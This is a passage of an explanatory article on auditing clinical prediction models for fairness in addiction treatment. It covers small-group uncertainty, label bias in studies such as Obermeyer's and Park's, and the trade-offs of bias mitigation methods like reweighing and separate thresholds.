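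Comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates exaggerates the true difference because the auditor picks them after seeing their rates, and extreme rates tend to be those most distorted by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six summary measures they tested, including the highest rate divided by the lowest, overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

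Bootstrapping, a common way to get a margin of error, does not solve this problem. It draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues used it to estimate the variance in performance between 100 groups whose true performance was identical, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95 percent intervals contained zero, because each resample adds a second layer of chance differences to those already in the data. When they subtracted the variance expected from both layers, about 99 percent of the intervals contained zero.

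They then audited a model that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. An auditor who wants to keep the simpler ratio can avoid most of the problem by choosing the benchmark group before looking at the results.

### Twenty people in an alcohol study

In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) followed 151 people in Madison, Wisconsin, for up to three months. All had alcohol use disorder and had stopped drinking one to eight weeks earlier. They answered four short smartphone surveys a day about drinking, craving, stress, mood and their confidence in staying sober. Every hour, the researchers' models estimated the chance of a lapse (any drinking) during a 24-hour period that began immediately or up to two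 weeks later.

The AUC was 0.91 for predictions about the next 24 hours and 0.85 for predictions about a day two weeks ahead. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for the first group in each pair, with 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Groups compared | People | Gap, next 24 hours | Gap, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White or Hispanic, and non-Hispanic White | 20 and 131 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.22) | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) |
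| Below and above the poverty line | 49 and 102 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Women and men | 74 and 77 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06) | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |

Wyant and colleagues describe the evidence as strong for all three comparisons, but for poverty the interval for the next 24 hours includes zero.

The number of predictions makes the study look larger than it is. The 24-hour model had 274,179 labeled periods, or about 1,800 per person, so the 20 participants who were not White or were Hispanic supplied roughly 36,000. Hourly predictions for one person overlap heavily, and the sample for judging how the model would work for new people in this group is still 20. Just over half of all participants lapsed during the study. If the same share lapsed in this group, the estimate of how well the models recognize lapses there comes from about 11 people.

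In each split, the researchers put all of a person's data in either training or testing, so no model was tested on someone it had trained on. They produced the 30 test sets by dividing the same 151 people into five parts, six times over. Each set had about 30 people, including about four from the smallest group. Because the repeats reuse the same people, the intervals probably understate how much the gap would change if the smallest group had 20 different people in it.

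Wyant and colleagues call the fairness results preliminary and advise caution because of the small groups. They suspect that the models did worse for participants of color (13 percent of the sample) and those below the poverty line (32 percent) mainly because the training data included too few of them. Underrepresentation cannot fully explain the results, since the models also did worse for women, who made up 49 percent of the sample. For this, they suggest that the survey questions reflect theories of relapse built largely on studies of men. They also note that people who fear stigma may report fewer lapses, in which case some of the apparent errors would be errors in the outcome data.

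### Merging groups and combining them

The group of 20 consisted of eight Black participants, three American Indian or Alaska Native participants, two Asian participants and seven of another race or more than one. Four of the 20 were Hispanic. The group's gap of 0.13 might come from poor predictions for all 20 or very poor predictions for a few, and the published result isn't detailed enough to tell which.

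Merging groups can also hide a large disparity. In Kursuncu and colleagues' outpatient data, LightGBM selected 30 percent of Alaska Natives and 78 percent of American Indians, who had almost twelve times as many records. Many datasets combine these two groups into one category. The merged selection rate would be about 74 percent, well above the 59 percent for White patients, and an auditor would conclude that the model favored the combined category, even though it selected Alaska Natives at the lowest rate of any group.

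Leaving small groups out also hides them, and Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalize people whom the data already underrepresent. It is better to publish the small group's figures with their wide intervals, and to show a merged result beside them if merging the groups makes clinical or social sense.

Groups can become very small when auditors combine variables, for example to see how a model treats homeless patients of a particular race. The residential data have 638 Alaska Native records. If these patients were homeless as often as residential patients overall (16 percent), about 100 records would remain, with about 30 of them in the test set. Around ten of those 30 would be long stays. If the model identified seven of the ten, the interval for its true positive rate would run from about 40 to 89 percent.

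Ten racial categories and four housing categories make 40 combined groups. If an auditor tests each group for a gap at the usual 5 percent level, about two will appear to have a gap even if no group does. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which makes each confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which examines where clinical models disagree about patients, recommends reporting this kind of adjustment and the statistical power for each group. In its application, a broad group of heart patients gave the clearest result, while estimates for smaller combinations were less certain.

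Researchers can foresee many of these shortages before they build a model. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) gives an example involving kidney injury. A standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. Another 56 would have no recorded ethnicity.

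### Patients in the "unknown" category

Kursuncu and colleagues kept the "unknown" categories because a missing answer might reveal something about the patient. But payment source is optional for states, so a missing answer there often reflects the state's practices more than the patient. The public file uses the same code whether staff did not know the answer or the state never asked the question.

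An "unknown" category can determine whether a model passes an audit. In residential care, the random forest selected 33 percent of patients with no recorded marital status and 73 percent of married patients. The ratio of 0.45 fails the four-fifths rule. Without the unknown category, which has 14 percent of the records, the lowest rate is 63 percent, for people who had never married, and the ratio rises to 0.86, which passes.

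Dropping incomplete records would not be safe either. LightGBM's ratio of 0.56 between self-paying and Medicaid outpatients leaves out the 630,443 records with no recorded payer. Suppose a tenth of those patients paid for themselves, half had Medicaid, and the model selected both groups at the unknown category's average rate of 54 percent. The overall rates would then be 49 percent for self-paying patients and 64 percent for Medicaid patients, a ratio of 0.77. If the model rarely selected the missing self-payers, the ratio could be lower than 0.56. Because the known groups are large, an ordinary confidence interval around 0.56 would be very narrow and would cover neither possibility.

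An auditor can repeat the calculation under several assumptions like these and publish the range. The auditor can also limit the comparison to states that record the payer for nearly everyone, though the result then applies only to those states.

Records that never reached the file are harder to deal with. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data are unrepresentative, unless researchers can say how the records were selected. The problem is worst when selection depends on both the outcome and the group or other patient characteristics. For example, programs that serve homeless patients might often fail to file a discharge record when someone drops out. The file would then contain too few homeless dropouts. A model could look accurate for homeless patients in the file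 while underestimating their risk of dropping out, and no test using only the file would reveal the error.

### When the patients change

A model can also be used on patients who differ from those in its training data. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, studied a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, defined as a new opioid prescription 90 to 180 days after surgery. Its developers used records of 41,929 Stanford patients, of whom 14.7 percent had the outcome. The researchers tested it on 397,150 Veterans Health Administration patients, of whom 34.3 percent had it.

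The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. It varied little across subgroups, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.01, except that it was 0.63 for patients with an opioid prescription in the year before surgery, compared with 0.68 for patients without one. The model also underestimated risk for many of these opioid-exposed patients. Retraining on the veterans' data raised the overall AUC to 0.82, but the disparity for opioid-exposed patients remained. A different algorithm narrowed the gaps for depression and ethnicity but widened those for gender and obesity.

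Naderalvojoud and colleagues also measured whether the model would help with decisions, using net benefit. With n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.20, the harm of one false alarm counts for a quarter of the benefit of finding one true case, and at 0.50 they count equally. A model is useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of both flagging everyone and flagging no one. For opioid-exposed patients, this required a threshold of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in the general cohort. Part of the difference arises because flagging everyone has a net benefit of zero when the threshold equals the base rate, so the more common the outcome, the higher the threshold at which a model starts to improve much on flagging everyone. A hospital that used 0.2 for all patients would gain little from the model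 in the opioid-exposed group, and similar AUCs would not reveal this.

Sample size complicates the comparison between the two health systems. The researchers found equal performance across groups at Stanford and several disparities among the veterans. The populations differed, but the Stanford test set also had only 8,301 patients, too few to detect small gaps in minority groups reliably. With nearly 400,000 veterans, even the difference between an AUC of 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others was statistically significant. That gap is almost certainly real in these data, but it may make no practical difference.

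Reweighting can help show whether a gap in accuracy between groups comes from differences in their mix of patients. Suppose a model is right about 80 percent of first-time patients and 60 percent of returning patients, whether or not they are homeless. If 75 percent of all patients but only 25 percent of homeless patients are first-time patients, the model's accuracy is 75 percent overall and 65 percent for homeless patients. The auditor gives returning patients more weight until the whole population has the same mix as the homeless group. Overall accuracy then falls to 65 percent, so treatment history accounts for the entire gap.

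*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* recommends adding such comparisons to the ordinary ones and choosing the matching variables based on how the groups are known to differ. Matching on patient characteristics can explain a gap if those characteristics carry the same risk in every group, but not if, say, a previous treatment episode predicts dropout for housed patients and not for homeless ones. A reweighted comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the developers had data on too few returning patients, the gap would still vanish after reweighting, although better data might have reduced the original gap.

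### What an audit table should report

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends checking how robust predictions are in subgroups, according to the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025). Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that auditors should also document their design choices, because some of these choices affect the results. For a model in addiction treatment, a reader needs at least the following:

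- the number of people and of records in each group's test data, and how many had the outcome
- the base rate, selection rate, true and false positive rates and calibration for each group, with intervals
- differences as well as ratios, measured against a benchmark group that the auditors chose in advance
- the threshold, and the decision it is meant to support
- which groups the auditors merged or left out, and why
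- the number of missing values in each grouping variable, with results under more than one assumption about them
- how many comparisons the auditors made, and the smallest gap they could have detected in each group.

In such a table, the row for attention deficit and disruptive behavior disorders would show that the model selected two of about seven test patients, a rate of 29 percent with an interval of roughly 8 to 64 percent. The ratio column could read "too few patients to judge".

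## Does the finding depend on what the model is trained to predict?

A larger sample narrows the margin of error around a false positive rate, but it doesn't help if the recorded outcome (the label) is wrong. The error rates in the earlier sections all depend on the label being correct. Label bias occurs when the mismatch between the label and what the clinic needs to know is larger for some groups than for others. For example, a record of care depends on who was ill, but also on who could get an appointment, who could pay and what clinicians wrote down.

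The choice of label can reverse the result of an audit. In one group of Medicaid patients with opioid use disorder, two definitions of "high risk" produced models that favored White patients, and two produced models that favored Black patients.

### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known example comes from general medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses and primary care doctors. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker. It did not use race as an input.

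At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The model was trained to predict cost, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. The model still looked fair when judged on cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

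Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

### Four definitions of "high risk"

In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2020), Park, Singh and their IBM colleagues applied the same idea to opioid use disorder. They imagined a health system that cannot offer medication to everyone and uses a model to find the patients at greatest risk. In that system, a high-risk rating is the favorable prediction because it leads to treatment.

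The data were insurance claims from 2013 to 2017 for 42,525 Medicaid patients, 32,518 White and 10,007 Black. Medicaid covered each patient for a full year before and after their first diagnosis, and none had received treatment for the disorder before that diagnosis.

In the year after diagnosis, 24.1 percent of the White patients and 8.6 percent of the Black patients received medication. The odds of receiving it (the number who did divided by the number who did not) were 3.36 times as high for White patients. Adjusting for clinical risk factors and earlier use of health services lowered this ratio only to 3.18 (95 percent interval 2.95 to 3.43), so differences in those factors explain little of the gap.

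Park and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as unequal treatment, if their assumptions hold. They do not list the patient's state among their adjustments, although state Medicaid programs differ in what they cover. They also do not say which medications they counted, and the true gap could differ if they missed some methadone treatment. The measured gap is wider than the one Samples and colleagues found in Medicaid claims after overdoses.

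The researchers then trained models to identify the top tenth of patients on each of four measures. The table describes the patients whom the gradient-boosted trees rated high-risk. Each pair of figures lists White patients first, then Black patients.

| Label: top tenth by | Group favored | Average total cost | Average cost of emergency psychiatric admissions | Received medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
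| Total health care cost | Black | $49,400 and $77,200 | $5,000 and $4,700 | 11.8% and 7.0% |
| Cost of emergency room visits | Black | $45,000 and $71,800 | $4,300 and $4,900 | 16.3% and 8.0% |
| Cost of emergency psychiatric admissions | White | $33,600 and $38,200 | $6,200 and $9,000 | 14.5% and 6.4% |
| Number of psychiatric diagnoses | White | $27,900 and $39,700 | $6,200 and $9,600 | 15.5% and 3.5% |

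The directions mostly follow from the data. Black patients in this cohort were older, had more other illnesses and had higher average care costs ($24,300 against $14,900), but they had slightly fewer psychiatric diagnoses (1.1 against 1.3). A cost label therefore helped Black patients here, whereas it disadvantaged them in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. A developer can't assume that a label biased against a group in one population will be biased the same way in another population.

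Only 4.8 percent of patients had an emergency psychiatric admission in the year before diagnosis. If the share also stayed below 10 percent in the following year, the label for the "top tenth" by cost of these admissions must include people who had none, and the paper does not explain how the researchers handled them.

Under all four labels, Black patients rated high-risk received medication less often than White patients rated high-risk. The choice of label changes which group the model appears to favor, but the gap in treatment existed before any model.

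Two fairness measures could disagree even when the label was the same. Park and colleagues compared selection rates and true positive rates between the two races. When the label was emergency room costs, the selection rates gave evidence of bias, but the true positive rates gave little. Both results can be correct, because selection rates also depend on base rates.

The researchers defend using the true positive rate here because an unnecessary offer of treatment is unlikely to harm anyone. On the poster for the study, Park and colleagues add that this reasoning fails if the treatment could cause harm.

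### Is a more specific label better?

Park and colleagues recommend a label tied to the specific problem, in this case substance use and mental health, over a broad measure such as total cost. This is reasonable because total cost includes surgery, diabetes care and other care unrelated to opioids, so a high-cost patient may not be the one who most needs medication for opioid use disorder.

But a specific label can still be biased. Patients receive a psychiatric diagnosis only if they see a clinician who will make it. When the model was trained to predict diagnoses, the Black and White patients it rated high-risk had the same average number of diagnoses, 3.1, but the Black patients' emergency psychiatric admissions cost 55 percent more. Black patients may have had to be sicker to receive as many diagnoses. The evidence for this is weak, because a few expensive admissions can shift an average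 and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

The two psychiatric labels also don't measure harm from opioids. An overdose label would come closer, but this cohort is poorly suited to testing one. Patients had to stay enrolled for a year after diagnosis, so the data exclude anyone who died in that year, including from an overdose.

Xue and colleagues used hospital admissions and emergency visits for opioid use disorder itself as their label, which fits Park and colleagues' advice better. This label still misses visits that staff record under another cause and people who avoid hospitals. A developer who follows the advice therefore also needs to find out how events are recorded and whether that differs between groups.

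### What a long stay measures

A stay in treatment can end because the patient has recovered or given up. It can also end because the insurer stops paying, the program's standard course is over or the facility needs the bed.

Suppose two residential patients both need 45 days of care, but one's insurer approves 28 days and the other's approves 60. If each leaves when the approved days run out or the need ends, the first stays 28 days and the second 45, so the label "more than 30 days" marks only the second as a long stay. A model trained on such records learns the insurers' rules as if they were facts about the patients. Kursuncu and colleagues found large differences by payer and region, which would be expected if this happens often, though they could have other causes.

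Length of stay is a better label for medication treatment, where continuing is part of the therapy. Wang and colleagues chose 180 days because earlier studies had found a substantially higher risk of relapse among patients who stopped within the first six months. But their label measures only days, so a patient who completes a planned course on day 170 counts as a retention failure, and one whom staff expel on day 190 counts as a success.

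TEDS-D also records a stay only after it ends. A clinic that opened in September 2019 could not contribute a stay of more than 180 days to that year's file. If new clinics mainly served one group, that group would appear to leave treatment sooner than it does.

### Who counts as a dropout

A dropout label depends on the discharge reason staff enter. Wang and colleagues' label leaves out patients whom the facility dismissed for breaking its rules and patients who went to jail. They reason that outreach and counseling are less likely to prevent these discharges.

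For a model used to choose which patients to phone, leaving jail out of the predicted outcome makes some sense, since a reminder call won't prevent an arrest. Leaving out dismissals is harder to defend, because a program can warn a patient or change its rules. A patient heading for dismissal may need support as much as one who is about to stop coming, but the label groups that patient with those who complete treatment.

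The distinction between dropping out and breaking the rules also depends partly on how a clinic records departures. If two clinics have 100 patients each and 60 stop attending at each clinic, one may record all 60 as dropouts, while the other records 40 as dropouts and dismisses the other 20 for breaking its attendance rule.

A model that correctly identifies everyone who will stop attending has no false positives at the first clinic. At the second, 60 patients have no recorded dropout, and the audit counts 20 of them, the dismissed patients, as false positives, a rate of 33 percent. If the clinics served different racial groups, an audit by race would report a wide gap in false positive rates, even though the model was right about every patient.

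Some of the false alarms for Black patients in Wang and colleagues' models could have arisen this way. An auditor could check in TEDS-D how many of the wrongly flagged patients had completed treatment and how many had left because they were dismissed or jailed. A single false positive rate combines these groups, although they need different responses.

### Who gets a diagnosis

Models that predict opioid use disorder usually learn from diagnoses in medical records or insurance claims. A person with the disorder who never sees a doctor, or whose doctor never asks about drugs, is counted as not having it. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) cites research showing that clinicians are more likely to see Black patients as drug-seeking. Such suspicion could instead lead to extra or mistaken diagnoses. Poor access to care and excess suspicion may affect the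 same group, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

Angela Kilby, an economist then at Northeastern University, built a model of this kind to imitate a commercial score that doctors see when they check a patient's prescriptions. Her paper *Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting Opioid Use Disorder using Machine Learning* appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computer systems. According to WIRED, she used claims for about 7 million people with insurance through an employer, and trained the model to recognize people who were diagnosed after an opioid prescription.

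About 23,000 people had a diagnosis. Kilby excluded 56 percent of them from the training cases because they had an addiction before their first prescription. When the model flagged only people at or above the 99th percentile of risk, 11 percent of those flagged had a diagnosis. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, fewer than 5 percent did.

These figures count every flagged person without a diagnosis as a false alarm, but some of them may have had the disorder. If only half of the flagged people with the disorder had a diagnosis, the true share with the disorder would be 22 percent instead of 11, and 78 of every 100 flagged people would still not have it. Missing diagnoses would have to be very common for the model's precision to be high, but a much smaller difference in diagnosis rates between groups could distort a comparison by race or income.

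### How an audit can pass a harmful model

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 50 with opioid use disorder. People in group A see doctors regularly, and 40 of the 50 have a diagnosis. In group B, only 20 do. Nobody without the disorder has a diagnosis in either group. The table shows what happens if a model predicts the diagnoses perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disorder | 50 | 50 |
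| People with a diagnosis | 40 | 20 |
| People whom the model flags | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate, judged by diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by diagnosis | 0% | 0% |
| Share of people with the disorder whom the model flags | 80% | 40% |

This model satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, yet it misses 30 of the 50 people in group B who have the disorder. If a flag leads to an offer of treatment, the people who already had less contact with doctors also get fewer offers. Only the parity ratio of 0.50 indicates a problem, and a developer could argue that it matches the difference in diagnosis rates.

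A better model might flag all 50 people with the disorder in each group. It would look worse when judged by diagnosis, because its positive predictive value would be 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, and its false positive rate would be three times as high in group B. An auditor who relied on error rates would choose the first model.

In general, if s is the share of people with the disorder who have a diagnosis, then

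share of true cases flagged = s × (flag rate among diagnosed cases) + (1 − s) × (flag rate among undiagnosed cases)

An audit based on diagnoses measures the flag rate only among diagnosed cases. It doesn't measure s or the flag rate among undiagnosed cases, and both can differ between groups. The same limit applies to the Florida model described earlier, whose miss rates cover only patients who eventually received a diagnosis. The racial gap in miss rates among everyone with the disorder could be wider or narrower.

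More data can make the problem worse. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* quotes the researcher Nyarko on the common belief in machine learning that giving an algorithm more data cannot do harm. Suppose a developer adds the number of past doctor visits as an input. The model may then predict diagnoses more accurately, because people who rarely see a doctor are rarely diagnosed. But its scores for group B would fall, even though the disorder is equally common in both groups.

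### Predicting who would benefit

Even a perfect record of the disorder, or of dropout, would leave a clinic with another question. It has to decide whom to help, so it needs to know how much its help would change the outcome. For an outcome the clinic wants to prevent,

benefit = P(outcome if the clinic does nothing) − P(outcome if the clinic acts)

Suppose a weekly phone call lowers one patient's risk of dropping out from 60 to 58 percent and another's from 40 to 25 percent. A model trained on past dropouts would rank the first patient higher, but the second would gain much more from the call.

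Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Park and colleagues' data show how this assumption can affect the choice of label. Patients who received medication had fewer emergency room visits and lower costs than comparable patients who did not, but the researchers found no association between medication and overdose. If the medication caused these differences, emergency room visits would be a useful label for deciding who should get it, even though they are a broader measure than the psychiatric labels. The comparison is only suggestive, because patients who accept medication may differ from those who don't in ways that claims data don't record.

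Kilby found a similar problem with opioid prescriptions. She told WIRED that a high score from her model was not correlated with how much a person's chance of developing opioid use disorder would fall, though the article gives no figures. The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) gives the example of a patient who already has an addiction. Another prescription does not change that, but refusing it could raise the risk of a fatal overdose if the patient turns to street drugs. An audit could find equal error rates in every group without showing whether acting on the score helps anyone.

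### Better outcomes to predict

The most direct remedy is an outcome that researchers measure the same way for everyone, for example with interviews and drug tests on fixed dates. The smartphone study of alcohol lapses came close, though it relied on people to report their own drinking. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare their model's scores with blood pressure and blood sugar readings. Addiction has no equivalent laboratory measure, since a drug test detects recent use but not a disorder.

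Linked records would improve the labels in TEDS-D. If Denise stops attending after 40 days, the file might record only that she dropped out. She might have started buprenorphine with a family doctor the following week, gone to jail or died. Researchers cannot link the public file to other records, but a state agency that knows patients' identities could connect discharges to later admissions, insurance claims and death certificates. It could then distinguish people who left treatment from those who continued it somewhere else.

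Linked data also have gaps. Medicaid claims stop when a person loses coverage, which may happen more often in some groups, and hospital records omit overdoses that friends reverse at home with naloxone. Deaths are recorded more reliably, but they are rare enough that an audit of a small group would have very wide margins of error.

An auditor can also test the label by giving a random sample of patients from each group the same structured diagnostic interview and comparing the results with their medical records. If 5 percent of people have the disorder, 1,000 interviews per group would find about 50 cases in each. That would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between groups A and B, where doctors had diagnosed 80 and 40 percent of cases, but probably not a difference between 80 and 70 percent.

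## Can changing the model remove the disparity, and at what cost?

Developers can usually shrink a gap in error rates to a few percentage points through bias mitigation, which means changing the training data, the training procedure or the thresholds. Usually, though, some patients then get more false alarms, or the model misses more of the patients it should find. These methods also rely on the recorded label being correct, so they can't fix a dropout label that depends on how each clinic fills in its forms.

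### How three common methods work

Reweighing changes the data before training. The developer gives each record a weight that depends on the patient's group A and outcome Y:

weight = P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Take 100 invented patients, 40 homeless and 60 housed, of whom 60 drop out:

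| Patients | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless, dropped out | 30 | 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.30 = 0.8 | 24 |
| Homeless, did not drop out | 10 | 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 1.6 | 16 |
| Housed, dropped out | 30 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.30 = 1.2 | 36 |
| Housed, did not drop out | 30 | 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.8 | 24 |

In the weighted data, 60 percent of each group drops out (24 of 40 and 36 of 60), so training on them doesn't push the model to score homeless patients higher on average. But 75 percent of the homeless patients actually dropped out, so the model's scores understate their risk. Reweighing brings the error rates closer together but makes the scores less well calibrated.

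Exponentiated gradient reduction works during training. The developer chooses which error rates to equalize and the largest gap to allow, ε. The algorithm then looks for the model f with the lowest prediction error L(f) that keeps every gap gₖ(f) within the limit:

minimize L(f) subject to |gₖ(f)| ≤ ε for every k

It does this in rounds:

1. Train a model and measure its gaps.
2. Where a gap exceeds the limit, raise the penalty for errors that widen it. If Black patients get too many false alarms, each of those false alarms now counts for more.
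3. Turn the penalties into new record weights, train again and repeat.

The final predictor is a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so two patients with identical records can get different predictions.

Threshold optimization keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. It searches for the cut-offs that satisfy the fairness condition with the fewest errors. With cut-offs of 0.45 for White patients and 0.55 for Black patients, a score of 0.50 would flag a White patient but not a Black patient, which raises legal and clinical questions. Moving a cut-off changes a group's true and false positive rates together, so separate cut-offs can rarely equalize both exactly. When they can't, the method can choose at random between two cut-offs for some patients.

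Wang and colleagues suggest reweighing as a first option when a clinic can retrain its model, because it needs little extra engineering. Exponentiated gradient reduction suits organizations that want an explicit limit on the gap and have the technical staff to enforce it. Separate thresholds are an option when the clinic cannot change the model, for example because it bought the model from a vendor.

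### What happened to the dropout predictions

Wang and colleagues tried all three methods on their TEDS-D models, correcting for race, ethnicity and age separately. In the gradient-boosted trees, the racial gap in false positive rates for dropout fell from about 27 points to 3.2 with reweighing, 4.5 with exponentiated gradient reduction and 1.4 with separate thresholds.

| Method | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black | Missed dropouts, White | Missed dropouts, Black | Accuracy |
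|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 57% | 44% | 21% | 62.6% |
| Reweighing | 34% | 37% | 40% | 39% | 62.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 50% | 54% | 25% | 24% | 63.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 37% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 62.4% |

Reweighing worked much better than removing race from the inputs, which left a gap of about 16 points in this model. A likely reason is that a model with race as an input can use it to offset other predictors that are correlated with race. The formula gives mild weights of 0.90 for Black patients who dropped out and 1.15 for those who did not.

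Reweighing hardly changed overall accuracy, but it redistributed the errors. If the reweighed model's error rates held across every episode in the study, it would produce about 4,600 fewer false alarms for Black patients and miss about 6,300 more dropouts among them. Its total error rate for Black patients would rise from 35.5 to 38.4 percent, while the rate for White patients would fall slightly.

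Whether this is an improvement depends on what the clinic does with a flag. The error rates imply that the original model flags 44 of every 100 White patients and 70 of every 100 Black patients. The reweighed model flags 47 and 51. If the clinic phones everyone flagged, it would make about the same number of calls with either model, but reweighing would mean fewer calls to Black patients, who drop out more often. If the clinic instead cuts take-home doses for flagged patients, reweighing would spare many Black patients an undeserved penalty.

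Exponentiated gradient reduction closed the gap mainly by flagging more White patients. Their false positive rate rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the rate for Black patients fell only from 57 to 54 percent. The share of all patients flagged rose from about 48 to 64 percent, which also explains why the model missed fewer dropouts. Wang and colleagues did not publish a comparison with an uncorrected model whose single threshold also flags 64 percent of patients, which researchers would need to separate the effect of the fairness limit from the effect of flagging more people.

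### Where the corrections fell short

Separate thresholds worked poorly in the neural network. The racial gap in false alarms for dropout fell only from 28 to 20 points, and false alarms became more common in both groups, rising from 29 to about 47 percent for White patients and from 57 to 67 percent for Black patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, which left little room to adjust the thresholds. This explanation may be incomplete, since a threshold can fall between any two different scores. Reweighing reduced the gap in the same network to about 4 points.

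A correction can also overshoot. Before reweighing, the gradient-boosted trees' false positive rate for dropout was 15 percentage points higher for Hispanic patients than for other patients. Afterwards it was 3 percentage points lower.

The drawbacks are clearest in the age corrections to predictions of stays over 180 days. In this table, each set of three figures is for patients aged 18 to 24, 25 to 54, and 55 or over, in that order.

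| Method | Long stays identified | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22%, 29%, 67% | 8%, 11%, 44% | 65.9% |
| Reweighing | 29%, 32%, 28% | 12%, 13%, 13% | 65.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 30%, 32%, 31% | 13%, 13%, 15% | 65.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 65%, 66%, 65% | 41%, 41%, 43% | 61.4% |

Reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction made the groups equal mostly by identifying far fewer of the older patients who stayed in treatment. If a clinic gave priority for scarce places to patients with long predicted stays, more than half of the older patients whom the original model had correctly identified would lose that priority, and younger patients would gain little.

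Using separate thresholds for each age group kept the rate for older patients unchanged and raised the other groups' rates to match, but false positives among the youngest patients became about five times as common. The model's accuracy fell to almost exactly what a clinic would get by predicting that nobody stays more than 180 days. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge the result, because the adjusted model finds two-thirds of the long stays, while that prediction would find none.

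### Treatment completion at one large provider

Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*, used records of 10,673 inpatient and outpatient encounters with 9,369 patients at the Hazelden Betty Ford Foundation between 2000 and 2019. The foundation is one of the largest nonprofit addiction treatment providers in the United States. The model predicts failure to complete treatment, meaning the patient left against advice or at the staff's request. This happened in 14 percent of encounters.

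The researchers first trained a logistic regression for accuracy. They then kept adjusting its coefficients to reduce the gaps in true and false positive rates, once for race and once for sex. Specificity, in the last column, is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model does not flag, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

| Model | Disparity by race | Disparity by sex | True positive rate | Specificity |
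|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.073 | 0.060 | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Adjusted for race | 0.030 | not reported | 80.4% | 75.3% |
| Adjusted for sex | not reported | 0.028 | 78.3% | 75.5% |

Of every 1,000 encounters, about 857 ended in completed treatment. Adjusting for race lowered specificity by 0.052, which adds about 45 false alarms (857 × 0.052) to the previous 167 or so. The adjusted model also correctly predicts about one more failure to complete treatment. Lucas and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they consider it worse to miss a patient who could have used extra help.

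The paper does not give error rates for each group, so it's unclear which patients got the extra false alarms. About 90 percent of the encounters involved patients recorded as Caucasian, so most of the extra false alarms were probably in that group. The AUC stayed at about 0.86, so the model ranked patients about as well as before. A different threshold might therefore recover some of the lost specificity, but it might also reopen the gap between groups.

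The improvement in racial disparity is uncertain. All patients who were not Caucasian form one group, with 183 failures to complete treatment, or about 18 in each test set. If the model correctly identifies one more or one fewer of those 18, the group's true positive rate changes by more than 5 points and the disparity measure by almost 3, while the whole improvement was 4.3 points. Averaging over ten random splits helps somewhat, but every split draws on the same 183 encounters.

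The size of the original gap is also unclear. The text describes the disparity measure as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, but the printed formula squares the gaps first. If the published figures follow the formula, the typical gap fell from about 27 percentage points to 17, which would still be large.

When Lucas and colleagues adjusted the model for race, days in intensive outpatient treatment and mental health symptoms rose in the ranking of important predictors, while documented risk of relapse and days in continuing care fell. The researchers suggest that patients from marginalized groups may benefit from treatment that lets them stay in their own communities. That may be true, but the rankings are weak evidence about which treatment works because they only describe how the model changed.

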